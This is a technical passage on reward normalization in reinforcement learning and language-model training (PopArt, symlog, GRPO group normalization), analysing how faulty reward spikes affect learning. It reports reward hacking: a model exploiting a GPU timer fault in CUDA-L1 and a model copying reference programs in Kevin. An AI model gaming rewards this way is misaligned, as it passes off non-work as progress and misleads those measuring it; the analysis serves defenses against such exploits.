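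However, a limit on raw rewards requires some knowledge of the range of honest rewards, which normalization was supposed to make unnecessary. The limit can be generous, since clipping at 1,000 would let the standard deviation rise only to about 7. If a rough limit is unavailable, the code can clip each raw reward at 10 times the current standard deviation of the return before updating. This fails at the start, when there is no reliable estimate yet, and the limit gradually rises if large rewards keep coming, whether they are honest or come from an exploit.

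**Forgetting old data** makes a spike's effect larger at first but shorter. With a decay of 0.99999 per step, each new value has a weight of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, and the spike's influence then fades exponentially. Elsayed and colleagues tried this decay in place of the cumulative average and saw very similar performance. According to williamFalcon's notes, Schulman advised using all the data since the beginning, because a scale based on recent data changes faster than the optimizer can follow. Forgetting doesn't remove NaN or infinity, since multiplying either by 0.99999 leaves it unchanged.

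**A robust estimate of spread**, such as the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, in principle ignores rare outliers. One faulty reward in a batch of 2,048 barely changes the percentiles of the rewards, but it can greatly change the percentiles of the returns. If the batch comes from one continuous episode and the spike arrives at its end, the spike inflates the returns of hundreds of earlier steps, and the 95th percentile of the returns is about 360,000. If the batch comes from 64 environments that contribute 32 steps each, the same spike affects at most 1.6% of the returns and barely changes the 95th percentile. The percentile becomes inflated once an agent triggers the fault often enough to affect more than 5% of the batch.

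One can measure the spread in a run known to be clean, then freeze it as a **fixed divisor**. Both wrappers allow this, and lagom accepts a constant variance directly. Later spikes can't change the scale, but it also won't adjust if the agent's legitimate returns grow a hundredfold.

Lee and colleagues' rule is the most vulnerable in the table because its running maximum never falls. The maximum keeps steady high returns within range, but it also makes the effect of a single faulty return permanent, so this rule particularly needs raw rewards to be clipped first.

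Once a spike has entered the running statistics, the remaining option is to restore saved ones. VecNormalize saves its mean and variance but not the running return, U, which starts from 0 after loading. Code that resets the variance during a live run also has to clear U, because fifty steps after the spike U is still about 605,000 and would push the restored standard deviation back up to about 4,300.

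The networks should come from the same checkpoint as the statistics. If training has continued for long after the spike, the value network has adapted to rewards 7,100 times too small. Restoring only the old divisor would multiply every target by 7,100 at once. This would disrupt the network much like a spike, except that the targets would stay large.

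## Rescaling or compressing the learning targets: PopArt and its alternatives

When a running normalizer changes its divisor, the rewards change scale but the value network's predictions don't. After the spike in the VecNormalize example, the network was still predicting returns on a scale 7,100 times too large. PopArt avoids this mismatch by normalizing the value network's targets instead of the rewards and correcting the network's last layer each time the scale changes. Other methods compress the targets with a fixed function or restrict the values the network can output. Most of these methods protect the network from a spike but don't make the spike less valuable to the agent.

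### How PopArt works

The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". In the version by van Hasselt and colleagues, the last layer computes a normalized prediction, W·h(x) + b, and the agent converts it back to raw units:

f(x) = σ·(W·h(x) + b) + μ

Here μ and σ are a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. For each new target Y, the algorithm takes three steps:

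1. Update the statistics, where ν is the running average of the squared targets and β is a small step size:
   - μ′ = (1 − β)·μ + β·Y
   - ν′ = (1 − β)·ν + β·Y²
   - σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²)
2. Correct the last layer:
   - W′ = (σ/σ′)·W
   - b′ = (σ·b + μ − μ′)/σ′
3. Train the network toward the normalized target (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that step 2 leaves every prediction unchanged. Inserting the new values into the formula for f gives

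σ′·(W′·h(x) + b′) + μ′ = σ·W·h(x) + σ·b + μ − μ′ + μ′ = σ·(W·h(x) + b) + μ,

which is the old prediction. This holds for every input x, so only step 3 can change what the network predicts.

Proposition 2 limits the size of the normalized target. Let d = Y − μ be the distance of the new target from the old mean. The mean moves a fraction β of the way toward Y, so the remaining distance is (1 − β)·d. The new variance works out to (1 − β)·(σ² + β·d²). Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives

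((Y − μ′)/σ′)² = (1 − β)·d² / (σ² + β·d²) ≤ (1 − β)/β.

A normalized target therefore cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, however large the raw target is. A larger spike raises σ′ almost in proportion, so the normalized target hardly grows. If β shrinks as 1/t, so that every past target has equal weight, the limit becomes √(t − 1). This is why VecNormalize's division turned a spike after a million steps into about 1,000. With a constant β, the limit stays the same throughout training.

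### A spike of 1,000,000

Suppose the targets so far have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.0001. A target of 1,000,000 moves the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to about 9,999.5. The normalized target is then (1,000,000 − 100)/9,999.5 = 99.995, which matches the limit in Proposition 2 to three decimals.

If all later targets are ordinary, the excess in ν shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per update. The standard deviation is back to 2 when 10⁸ · 0.9999ᵏ has fallen to 3, which takes about 173,000 updates. VecNormalize's cumulative average needed 1.7 × 10¹³ steps. A larger β makes the limit tighter and the recovery faster, at the price of a higher peak and noisier statistics:

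| β | Normalized spike | Deviation after the spike | Updates until it is back to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 10,000 | 173,000 |
| 0.0003 | 57.7 | 17,300 | 61,400 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 99,500 | 2,200 |
| 0.316 | 1.47 | 465,000 | 67 |

Learning slows sharply during the recovery. Right after the spike, targets of 1 and 2 become −0.0099 and −0.0098, a difference of only 0.0001. Proposition 3 shows that the slowdown is in the lower layers: with plain gradient descent, PopArt produces the same predictions as an ordinary network whose lower-layer updates are divided by σ². At σ = 10,000, the lower layers learn at a hundred-millionth of their previous rate, and they stay below 1% of it for about 138,000 updates.

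The same proposition implies that PopArt does not protect the last layer. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.0001, a target of 1,000,000 moved each last-layer weight by 100. With PopArt, each normalized weight moves by only 0.01, but the formula for f multiplies that change by 10,000, so the effective change is still 100. The next similar input still gets a prediction of roughly 1,000 instead of 1. PopArt helps when the resulting error of about 1,000 passes back through weights of about 100. Their product is 100,000 in an ordinary network, and PopArt divides it by 10⁸ to give 0.001.

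One faulty reward can also produce several faulty targets. DQN-style agents store their experience and train on random samples of it. If they train on a batch of 32 after every four steps, a common setting, they use each stored reward eight times on average, and the spike restarts the recovery each time. Agents that favor experiences with large errors when sampling, such as the one in *Observe and Look Further*, are likely to sample the spike more often.

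### When the bound fails

Proposition 2 assumes finite targets and exact arithmetic. An infinite target makes the mean infinite and the standard deviation NaN. Step 2 then writes NaN into the last layer before any gradient step, so PopArt needs to check that targets are finite even more than a reward normalizer does.

Rounding can break the bound even when the rewards are correct. If returns have a mean μ of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1, their second moment ν is 100,000,001. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is 100,000,000, and subtracting μ² gives a variance of 0. Van Hasselt and colleagues recommend a lower limit on the variance for such cases. But if the code sets the standard deviation to a minimum of 0.0001, a return one unit above the mean becomes a normalized target of 10,000. Storing the statistics as 64-bit numbers avoids this problem.

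The order of the steps also matters. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) updated the network before the statistics. They mention the reverse order as an option but did not need it. With their order, the first spike reaches the network on the old scale, as a target of 1,000,000, so only a separate limit on the gradient can contain it.

They also averaged the targets within each 100-step stretch of experience before updating the statistics. If only one of the 100 targets contains the spike, the average is 10,000. With their β of 0.0003, the standard deviation rises to just 173. Even with the statistics updated first, the normalized spike would be about 5,800, compared with 57.7 without the averaging.

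Finally, they kept σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to prevent numerical problems. A single target above about 58 million would push σ to its upper limit. A target of a billion would normalize to 1,000, again far beyond the bound on normalized targets.

### What the experiments measured

Van Hasselt and colleagues used their integer-reading task, with its rare target of 65,535, to test the two parts of PopArt separately. One network had no normalization, another rescaled its targets but skipped the last-layer correction, and a third used full PopArt. They searched a grid of step sizes for each variant and repeated each run 50 times.

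| Variant | Best step size for the weights | Best β | Error between large targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.0003 | — | Almost flat |
| Rescaling only | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Falls, but jumps after each large target |
| PopArt | 0.003 | 0.316 | Much lower |

Without the correction, each change of scale alters every prediction. If ordinary targets have a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 296, one large target at β = 0.0001 changes a correct prediction of 807 to about 1,230. At β = 0.316, it would change a correct prediction of 512 to about 21,000, which is why the uncorrected variant needed a small β. PopArt could use β = 0.316 because rescaling did not change its predictions, and at that value no normalized target exceeded 1.47.

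The large target always came with the same distinctive input, sixteen ones, so the network could learn it as a separate case. A timing fault that affects ordinary programs at random comes with no distinctive input, so the network can only blend the spike into its predictions for similar programs.

The team measured the size of Double DQN's gradients in 57 Atari games and took each game's median over training. For the middle 95% of games, these medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipped rewards, and less than two with PopArt, from roughly 1 to 20. Clipping leaves a wide range because it equalizes the size of rewards but not their frequency, and a game with a reward at every step has much larger returns than one with a reward every thousand steps. PopArt's narrow range explains why one step size can suit all the games. But a median ignores rare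 events, so the measurement doesn't show the size of the largest single update.

Hessel and colleagues then trained one network to play all 57 games at once, using IMPALA with a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. The means differed widely, exceeding 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passing 15 in Bowling. With raw rewards, the median score was 107% of human level with PopArt and 0.3% without it. With clipped rewards, the median was 111% with PopArt and 60% without it. A control agent with separate value outputs per game but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the improvement came from the rescaling. Separate statistics also help contain faults, because a spike in one game inflates only that game's divisor.

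Results at small reward scales are less consistent. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested an actor-critic agent on Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. The agent learns a policy and a value network together. Luo multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and ran twelve seeds per setting. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

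| Reward scale | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt restored learning when rewards were large but not when they were small. The bonus for random behavior may explain the failure. Its weight was fixed at 0.01, while a catch earned only 0.001, so the bonus would dominate if the agent normalized its value targets but left its advantages in raw units. The multi-task version of PopArt also divides the advantages by the standard deviation, σ. The lower limit on σ did not cause the failure, since Luo found that σ stayed above it in every update at the small scale.

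In their 2019 comparison of clipping and PopArt, Hessel and colleagues also varied the reward scale, using a chain of nine positions and an agent that stored its values in a table. The agent without PopArt got rapidly worse as the scale moved away from 1 in either direction, while the PopArt agent learned well across several orders of magnitude. Both this test and Luo's multiplied every reward by the same constant, so they are good evidence that PopArt works at an unfamiliar scale, but they don't test what happens when one reward in a run is a million times too large.

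### When large rewards persist

Dann and Thangarajah built two games to test what happens when an agent discovers much larger rewards partway through a task. Ponglantis begins as Pong, where each point is worth 1. After the agent scores ten points, the game switches to Atlantis, where rewards are roughly 1,000 times larger. Exponential Pong doubles the reward each time the player scores, up to about a million.

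PopArt made no real progress beyond the Pong phase of Ponglantis. Dann and Thangarajah argue that this happens because the first large rewards raise the divisor, which shrinks the learning signal from Pong until the agent can no longer maintain the skill that gets it to Atlantis. When they made the Atlantis rewards 10 times smaller, PopArt still did poorly, and it learned reliably only when the rewards were 100 times smaller. It improved steadily when the two phases were reversed. It failed almost completely at Exponential Pong.

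The large rewards in these games were genuine, but a bug that gives 1,000 times the intended reward would affect the divisor in the same way. An agent that triggers such a bug may lose the ordinary skills it had learned. If it needs those skills to reach the bug, it may also lose the ability to trigger it again. The failure would then look like unstable training, although a reward bug caused it.

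### The spike keeps its full value

Clipping reduces a spike before the agent learns from it, while PopArt changes only the units in which the network learns. The formula for f converts the network's output back to raw units, and a value-based agent such as DQN picks the action with the highest raw prediction. If some action earns a faulty reward of 1,000,000 every time, the raw prediction for that action climbs toward 1,000,000 under PopArt, but would climb only toward 10 if rewards were clipped at 10.

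The same holds for rare faults. For the exploit that yields a reward of 1,000,000 once in 10,000 attempts, PopArt learns the correct average of 100, so the agent prefers the exploit to honest programs worth 1.25. A low cap on rewards would have removed that incentive. PopArt keeps training stable, which may even help the agent learn the exploit.

In an actor-critic agent that also normalizes its advantages, a single spike has a smaller effect on the policy. If the agent updates the statistics first, the advantage is about 100 instead of 1,000,000. That is still a hundred times an ordinary advantage, and it reinforces whatever the agent was doing. If the spikes recur, dividing by σ scales correct and faulty advantages equally, so the faulty ones remain larger by the same ratio.

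### Compressing with a square root

*Observe and Look Further* compresses the targets with a fixed function that needs no statistics:

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + ε·z, with ε = 0.01

The network learns compressed values. To build a target, the agent takes the compressed estimate for the next situation, undoes the compression, adds the reward in raw units and compresses the sum:

Y = h(r + γ·h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

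For a reward of 1,000,000 with no rewards after it, the square-root part of h gives 999 and the linear part ε·z gives 10,000, for a target of 10,999. The linear part exceeds the square-root part for rewards above about 10,000. Because it is one hundredth of the reward, h can never shrink a spike more than a hundredfold. An ordinary target of 1 becomes 0.42, so the compressed spike is still about 26,000 times as large as the ordinary target. The agent also uses a Huber loss, which limits the weight update more than the compression does.

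Dann and Thangarajah tested DQN with this compression alongside PopArt. DQN with compression eventually made some progress into the Atlantis phase and tolerated a jump in reward size of about 100 times, but it also failed at Exponential Pong.

### Why compressing targets differs from compressing rewards

Suppose one strategy earns eight rewards of 1 and another earns a single reward of 10, without discounting. The second is better, 10 to 8. Compressing each reward and then adding reverses the order:

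| | Eight rewards of 1 | One reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 8 | 10 |
| Compress each reward, then add | 3.39 | 2.42 |
| Add, then compress the total | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Because h is an increasing function, a larger total stays larger after compression. Compressing each reward before adding them up can change which total is larger, because h shrinks one large reward more than several small ones with the same sum. Reward clipping has the same problem.

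*Observe and Look Further* proves that learning with targets compressed by a function h converges to h applied to the true best values if the environment is deterministic and h is strictly increasing. Each step then undoes exactly the compression that the previous step applied, so the agent ranks actions as it would with raw targets.

The argument fails when outcomes are random, because a network trained on varying targets learns the average of the compressed values, which undervalues rare large gains. For example, a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 10 is worth 5 on average, more than a certain reward of 4. But the coin flip's compressed values average 1.21, while a certain 4 compresses to 1.28, so the agent takes the 4.

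This is an advantage when faults are rare. For the exploit that yields 1,000,000 once in 10,000 attempts, the compressed targets average 1.10, and undoing the compression gives a value of 3.3 instead of 100. But 3.3 is still more than the 1.25 from honest behavior, so the agent keeps choosing the exploit.

In stochastic environments, even convergence is uncertain. The proof that Dann and Thangarajah cite requires γ to be less than 1/(L₁·L₂), where L₁ is the steepest slope of h and L₂ the steepest slope of its inverse. For ε = 0.01, these slopes are 0.51 and 100, so the proof guarantees convergence only for γ below about 0.02. *Observe and Look Further* used 0.999 and trained successfully on Atari, so the condition is much stricter than practice requires. It still explains why h includes a linear term, because without that term the inverse grows steeper without limit and no γ satisfies the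 condition.

### Compressing with a logarithm

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, compresses much more strongly. Sullivan and colleagues give its function as

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1).

The function ln(1 + x) turns a target of 1,000,000 into 13.8 and a target of 1 into 0.69, so the spike is only 20 times the ordinary target. Even the largest finite 32-bit floating-point number becomes about 89, but infinity stays infinite.

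The inverse of the logarithm grows exponentially, so the convergence proof does not cover any discount factor. Dann and Thangarajah mention an earlier agent with logarithmic targets that matched DQN at γ = 0.96 but got worse at 0.99. That agent also clipped its rewards. When predictions are converted back to raw values, their errors grow with the values. An error of 0.1 in the compressed prediction changes a raw value of 1 by about 0.2 and a raw value of 1,000,000 by about 100,000.

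Symlog nearly removes the incentive to attempt a rare exploit. The compressed targets for the one-in-10,000 fault average 0.0014, which stays about the same when the compression is undone and is far below 1.25. But symlog reduces the influence of rare disasters just as heavily. If each step is its own episode, the earlier strategy with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 has a value of 0.85 under symlog instead of −9.01, so the agent prefers it to a safe 0.5. Under the square-root function its value is 0.03, so the agent correctly chooses the safe option.

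Both this benefit and this danger depend on averaging before undoing the compression. A network that predicts probabilities for a set of values can instead convert each value to raw units before averaging. It would recover the full 100 for the exploit and count the disaster at its true size.

Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO one at a time. Symlog was by far the most useful on Atari with raw rewards. On Atari with clipped rewards and on the Control Suite, whose rewards are already bounded, symlog made PPO slightly worse. If the reward program already has a tight bound, there is little reason to compress the targets as well.

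### Percentile scaling passes the spike on

DreamerV3 divides the returns it uses for policy updates by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over recent batches. It divides only when this distance is greater than 1, which avoids amplifying noise when returns are small. Sullivan and colleagues applied the same divisor to PPO's advantages.

One faulty return hardly moves the percentiles, so the ordinary advantages keep their size, whereas PopArt would shrink them by a factor of 10,000. But the divisor also doesn't grow to offset the spike. If correct speed rewards lie between 1 and 1.25, the distance between the percentiles is below 1, so the code doesn't divide the advantages, and one of about 1,000,000 reaches the policy update.

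In an appendix, van Hasselt and colleagues describe a percentile version of PopArt with the same property. It chooses μ and σ so that a given share of targets, such as 95%, lies between −1 and 1 after normalization. Each target moves the percentile estimates by less than β, however extreme it is. For normally distributed targets with a standard deviation of 1, σ settles at 1.96, and a spike of 1,000,000 normalizes to about 510,000, compared with 99.995 under standard PopArt.

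An estimate of spread that ignores outliers therefore needs a separate clip. Dividing by the standard deviation limits a spike because the spike inflates the standard deviation, but this also shrinks the ordinary data. Sullivan and colleagues found that percentile scaling worked best with PPO's usual normalization of advantages within each batch. With one-step episodes and a single spike in a batch of 2,048, that normalization reduces the spike to about 45.

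When the fault affects more than 5% of a batch, the percentiles react. At DreamerV3's decay of 0.99 per batch, the first such batch raises the divisor to about 10,000. Sullivan and colleagues had to slow this moving average by raising the decay to 0.995 on the Control Suite and 0.999 on Atari, because returns on the Control Suite could drift to zero when the average adapted too quickly.

### Value networks with a fixed range

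Some value networks divide a fixed range of values into bins and predict a probability for each bin, so they can only output values within that range. Training represents a target by splitting its weight between the two nearest bins. With bins at 10 and 20, a target of 13 puts 70% of its weight on 10 and 30% on 20, which keeps the weighted average at 13. A target beyond the last bin is clipped because all its weight goes to that bin.

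This design also limits the gradient, because the loss compares two sets of probabilities. Its derivative for each bin is the predicted probability minus the target's weight, a number between −1 and 1. A target of 1,000,000 therefore can't produce a larger gradient at the output layer than an ordinary target can.

How much the range limits the spike's value depends on where it ends:

- C51, an Atari agent, restricts returns to between −10 and 10, as Dann and Thangarajah note. The spike becomes 10.
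- The update rule that Luo studied compresses targets with the square-root function at ε = 0.001 and has bins from −300 to 300. The spike compresses to 1,999, so the clip cuts it to 300, which corresponds to a raw value of about 58,700.
- DreamerV3 has 255 bins from −20 to 20 after symlog. They cover raw values up to about 485 million. The spike lands at 13.8, well inside the range, and keeps its full value.

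Dann and Thangarajah's own method, Spectral DQN, bounds the outputs without lowering their weighted total. It splits each reward into 21 parts between −1 and 1, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and learns a separate value for each part. A reward of 1,000,000 fills the first nineteen parts and 91% of the twentieth. The agent then adds the weighted values to recover the full amount. The method made much more progress than PopArt in both of their Pong variants. As a defense against exploits, however, it shares PopArt's weakness, because it clips only rewards above 2,097,151 and preserves the full size of smaller ones.

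The table compares the methods on a one-step task where the best honest reward is 1.25, assuming the network has learned the average of its transformed targets.

| Method | Target for a spike of 1,000,000 | Learned value if every attempt triggers the fault | Learned value if 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt, β = 0.0001 | 99.995 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Square root, ε = 0.01 | 10,999 | 1,000,000 | 3.3 |
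| Symlog | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.0014 |
| Square root, ε = 0.001, bins to ±300 | 300 | 58,700 | 0.06 |
| Bins to ±10, no compression | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Reward clipped at ±10 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

None of these methods makes an exploit that always works less attractive than the best honest program.

If the bins end at the bound on the return, a fixed range also rules out impossible predictions, such as the DQN estimates above a million.

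In Sullivan and colleagues' tests on the game Breakout, PPO learned less well as the range became far too wide, possibly because fewer bins then covered the values that occurred. Setting the range too narrow did surprisingly little harm, and even ±1 lowered the score only slightly. This is because PPO uses its value network only as a baseline, and the policy learns from the advantage, which still contains the raw reward. For the same reason, a fixed range does not protect PPO's policy from a spike. If the reward is 1,000,000 and the network can predict at most 10, the advantage is at least 999,990.

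### Combining these methods with a clip

A loose limit on the raw reward removes most of these problems and still lets the target methods handle real variation in reward. If the code clips the speed reward at 5, the most that the 2 ms minimum allows, the same fault raises PopArt's standard deviation from 1 to about 1.001 instead of to 10,000. As with VecNormalize, the code has to clip the reward before updating the statistics.

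With the clip in place, the choice of method depends on the honest rewards. PopArt suits tasks whose reward scale is unknown or changes as the agent improves, as long as earning the large rewards doesn't require skills learned from rewards a hundred times smaller. Square-root compression suits a wide range of honest rewards, as in Ms. Pac-Man. Symlog handles an even wider range but is risky where rare, severe losses matter. The clip alone is enough for the speed reward, whose honest values differ by only a factor of 1.25.

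## Group-normalized rewards in language-model training: the case of GPU code

Many methods for training language models to write fast GPU code use no value network. They sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards limits how large an update any single answer can cause. But one faulty reward can still make training discourage the correct answers in its group.

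### The bound on a single answer

The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes G answers to one prompt, the reward program scores them, and group normalization turns each reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / σ,

where the mean and the standard deviation σ come from the same G rewards. Like PPO, GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%. The first gradient step on a batch happens before that limit takes effect, so the size of the advantage still matters.

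To see how large an advantage can get, let d be the distance of one reward from the group's mean. Distances from a mean add up to zero, so the other G − 1 distances must add up to −d. Their squares are smallest when the others share this equally, at −d/(G − 1) each, so

G·σ² ≥ d² + d²/(G − 1) = d²·G/(G − 1).

Rearranging gives |d|/σ ≤ √(G − 1). A single outlier among eight answers therefore has a normalized reward of at most √7 ≈ 2.65, whether its raw reward is a hundred or a trillion. PopArt has the same bound when it weights all past targets equally, with the number of targets in place of G.

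The squared advantages in a group of size G always add up to G, as *TRiMS* (2026) notes for rewards of 0 and 1. If one outlier in a group of eight has a squared advantage of 7, the other seven share the remaining 1 equally, so each has an advantage of about 0.38 with the opposite sign.

Some code computes σ by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which lowers the bound to (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for eight answers. The choice of which values to normalize together matters more. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to improve GPU programs over several turns. It normalized 16 attempts of four turns each as one group of 64, which raises the bound to about 7.9. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a trainer that pools every step of four long episodes. With up to 200 values in the pool, the bound can reach about 14.

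### Eight answers and one exploit

Suppose that of eight programs, three are wrong and earn 0, four are correct and as fast as the reference and earn 1 each, and one triggers the timing fault and earns 1,000,000. The mean reward is 125,000.5 and σ is about 330,719. The table shows the advantages under several treatments.

| Treatment | Exploit | Each correct program | Each wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
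| Group normalization only | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Advantages then clipped to ±1.5 | +1.50 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rewards first clipped to [0, 5] | +2.52 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| Rewards first clipped to [0, 2] | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Rewards first clipped to [0, 1] | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Without reward clipping, training discourages correct programs almost as strongly as wrong ones. Their rewards differ by 1, but dividing by σ, which is 330,719, leaves a difference of only 0.000003 between their advantages. Clipping the advantages afterwards weakens the push toward the exploit but can't restore that difference, so the rewards have to be clipped before the mean and σ are computed.

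Clipping the rewards to [0, 1] gives the exploit the same advantage as a correct program. It also removes any reward for being faster than the reference, so it suits a task that is only about correctness. A looser cap keeps some information about speed but can still push correct programs down. With one exploit at cap c, w wrong programs at 0 and all others at 1, the correct programs have a positive advantage only if

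c < w + 1.

With three wrong programs, the cap has to be below 4, so the cap of 5 in the table fails. As the model improves, w falls and the cap has to be lower. A cap of 3 protects the correct programs only in groups with at least three wrong ones.

Even if the exploit earned 18 instead of 1,000,000, its advantage would be 2.64 and the correct programs would get −0.30. An infinite reward turns all eight advantages into NaN, so the check for non-finite values is as necessary here as it is before a running normalizer.

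If k of the G answers in a group trigger the same spike, each of them gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each of the others gets −√(k/(G − k)). When four of eight answers trigger it, the advantages are +1 and −1. When seven do, each exploit gets +0.38 and the one honest answer gets −2.65. Once all eight earn the same faulty reward, every advantage is 0 and training no longer favors a return to honest programs.

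### Tiny differences at full size

The same division enlarges differences that are too small to matter. If eight correct programs are equally fast, but timing noise gives one a reward of 1.001 and the others 1.000, that program gets +2.65 and the rest get −0.38, just as if its reward had been a million. The small constant that trainers usually add to σ has almost no effect here, because it is 0.000001 in Wang's trainer, while σ is about 0.0003.

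Lowering the weight of an unreliable reward term may not help either. If the answers in a group differ only in that term, multiplying the term by 0.1 also multiplies the group's standard deviation σ by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same.

Wang observed this effect in agents that perform household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned a reward of 10 and failure earned 0. A small bonus for predicting the next observation could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, rewards differed only because of this bonus and a similarly small penalty for invalid actions. The division enlarged these differences to advantages of about 7 to 9. Reducing the weight on prediction from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no clear difference, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

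The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly and had stopped completing tasks. All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the standard division collapsed. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of training without the prediction reward. This is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse, although the small rewards were correct and no numerical fault occurred.

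*TRiMS* addresses a related problem in training that cuts answers off at a short length, where very few of the G answers may succeed. If only one does, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it the maximum advantage, which makes training unstable. *TRiMS* instead subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's makes a spike more harmful. In a batch of 128 groups of eight, one reward of 1,000,000 raises the batch's standard deviation to about 31,000. The exploit then gets an advantage of 28, and the other seven programs in its group get −4 each. In the other 127 groups, advantages shrink to a few hundred-thousandths, whereas standard group normalization confines the damage to one prompt. Batch-wide division therefore requires clipping the rewards first.

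### CUDA-L1's timing fault

*CUDA-L1* trained a model on KernelBench, a set of 250 machine-learning programs to rewrite in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. The reward was the speed of the rewritten program divided by that of the original, with no upper limit. According to *CUDA-L1*, 82 of the 250 programs generated in an early run benefited from a fault in the timer, which falsely raised the average speedup to 18-fold.

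The team fixed the timer so that it waits for all of the program's GPU work to finish before recording the end time. Instructions in the prompt had not been enough. The team also added a second model that inspects the code whenever a reward jumps, using the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits.

To catch random timing errors, the trainer also re-measures any program that appears more than three times as fast as the reference or more than twice as fast as the previous best. It uses another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This works well for one-off errors because they rarely repeat. But a program that exploits the timer can get the same false reading on both GPUs, so the timer repair is still necessary.

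The trainer also rounds speedups toward 1 at two decimals, so 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00. This turns many tiny differences into ties before group normalization can enlarge them. Some tiny differences remain, such as that between 1.109 and 1.111, which become 1.10 and 1.11. If the rest of the group is tied, normalization still makes that gap as large as it would make a big one.

A final defense, called reward smoothing, is meant to limit the influence of any single high reward:

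r_smooth = clip((r − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5).

Group normalization follows this smoothing. The paper defines μ and σ only as the mean and standard deviation of "the reward distribution", and whether the rule works depends on which rewards that distribution includes. If it includes only the group's own rewards, smoothing gives the eight-answer example one value of 1.5 and seven of about −0.38. The 1.5 is still a single outlier among nearly equal values, so group normalization raises it back to 2.65 and the clip has no effect.

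If μ and σ instead come from a large set of clean rewards, the rule works like a reward clip. Suppose the clean mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, as they are for three wrong and five correct programs. The rule then caps raw rewards at 1.35. After group normalization, the exploit gets +1.29 and each correct program gets +0.63.

The paper justifies the limit of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already a significant improvement. But the limit applies to standard deviations, so it corresponds to a 1.5-fold speedup only by coincidence. Capping rewards at a 1.5-fold speedup would also give very large improvements no more reward than routine ones. For example, one of the model's genuine improvements was a 64-fold speedup, which it achieved by replacing a full multiplication by a diagonal matrix with a much faster element-by-element operation.

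### Copied programs in Kevin

An exploit can get the maximum advantage without a reward spike. Baronio and colleagues trained a model, Kevin, with a reward of 0.3 plus the unclipped speedup for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. In early experiments, a smaller model often returned the reference program instead of writing GPU code. A copy runs about as fast as the original, so its speedup is about 1 and its reward about 1.3.

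If the other 15 answers in a group of 16 fail, the copy gets an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, the same as it would get with a reward of a million. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give it an advantage of 1.22. Baronio and colleagues therefore blame advantage normalization for reinforcing such programs disproportionately.

A cap on the speedup could not have helped, because the copied programs' rewards were normal in size. The team switched to a stronger base model, which produced more genuine successes, and later gave a reward of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions. Their diagnosis is plausible and the formula supports it, but they did not report a run without the division to measure its effect.

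### Removing the division

Without the division, tiny differences in reward stay tiny, but advantages are no longer bounded by √(G − 1). The exploit in the eight-answer example would have an advantage of about 875,000, and every other program would have one of about −125,000. Trainers that skip the division therefore need a bounded reward.

*AMDKernelVault* (September 2026) removed the division after training collapsed with it. Its reward gives 0.4 if a program compiles, another 1 if it is correct, and a speed bonus for speedups s of at least 1:

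min(0.375·(log₂ s)², 1.5).

The bonus reaches its cap at a fourfold speedup, so the total reward never exceeds 2.9. If the three wrong programs in the example fail to compile, the exploit gets an advantage of 1.84, each correct program gets +0.34 and each wrong one gets −1.06. These advantages are of ordinary size, and those of correct programs remain well above those of wrong ones.

Squaring the logarithm suppresses timing noise near a speedup of 1, but it also gives little reward for moderate real improvements. A speedup of 1.25 earns 0.04, while a faulty reading that reaches the cap earns 1.5. The condition s ≥ 1 is needed because the square of a negative logarithm is positive, so without it a program ten times slower than the reference would earn the full bonus.

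The paper gives two conflicting explanations of the collapse. In its analysis, the division turned small reward differences into large, unstable updates, as in Wang's experiment. In its table of reward settings, advantages instead shrank to about 10⁻⁸ with the division and were about 0.5 without it. Dividing by a small σ would normally enlarge advantages, so the two explanations probably describe different groups. The paper gives no benchmark scores for runs that differ only in whether they use the division.

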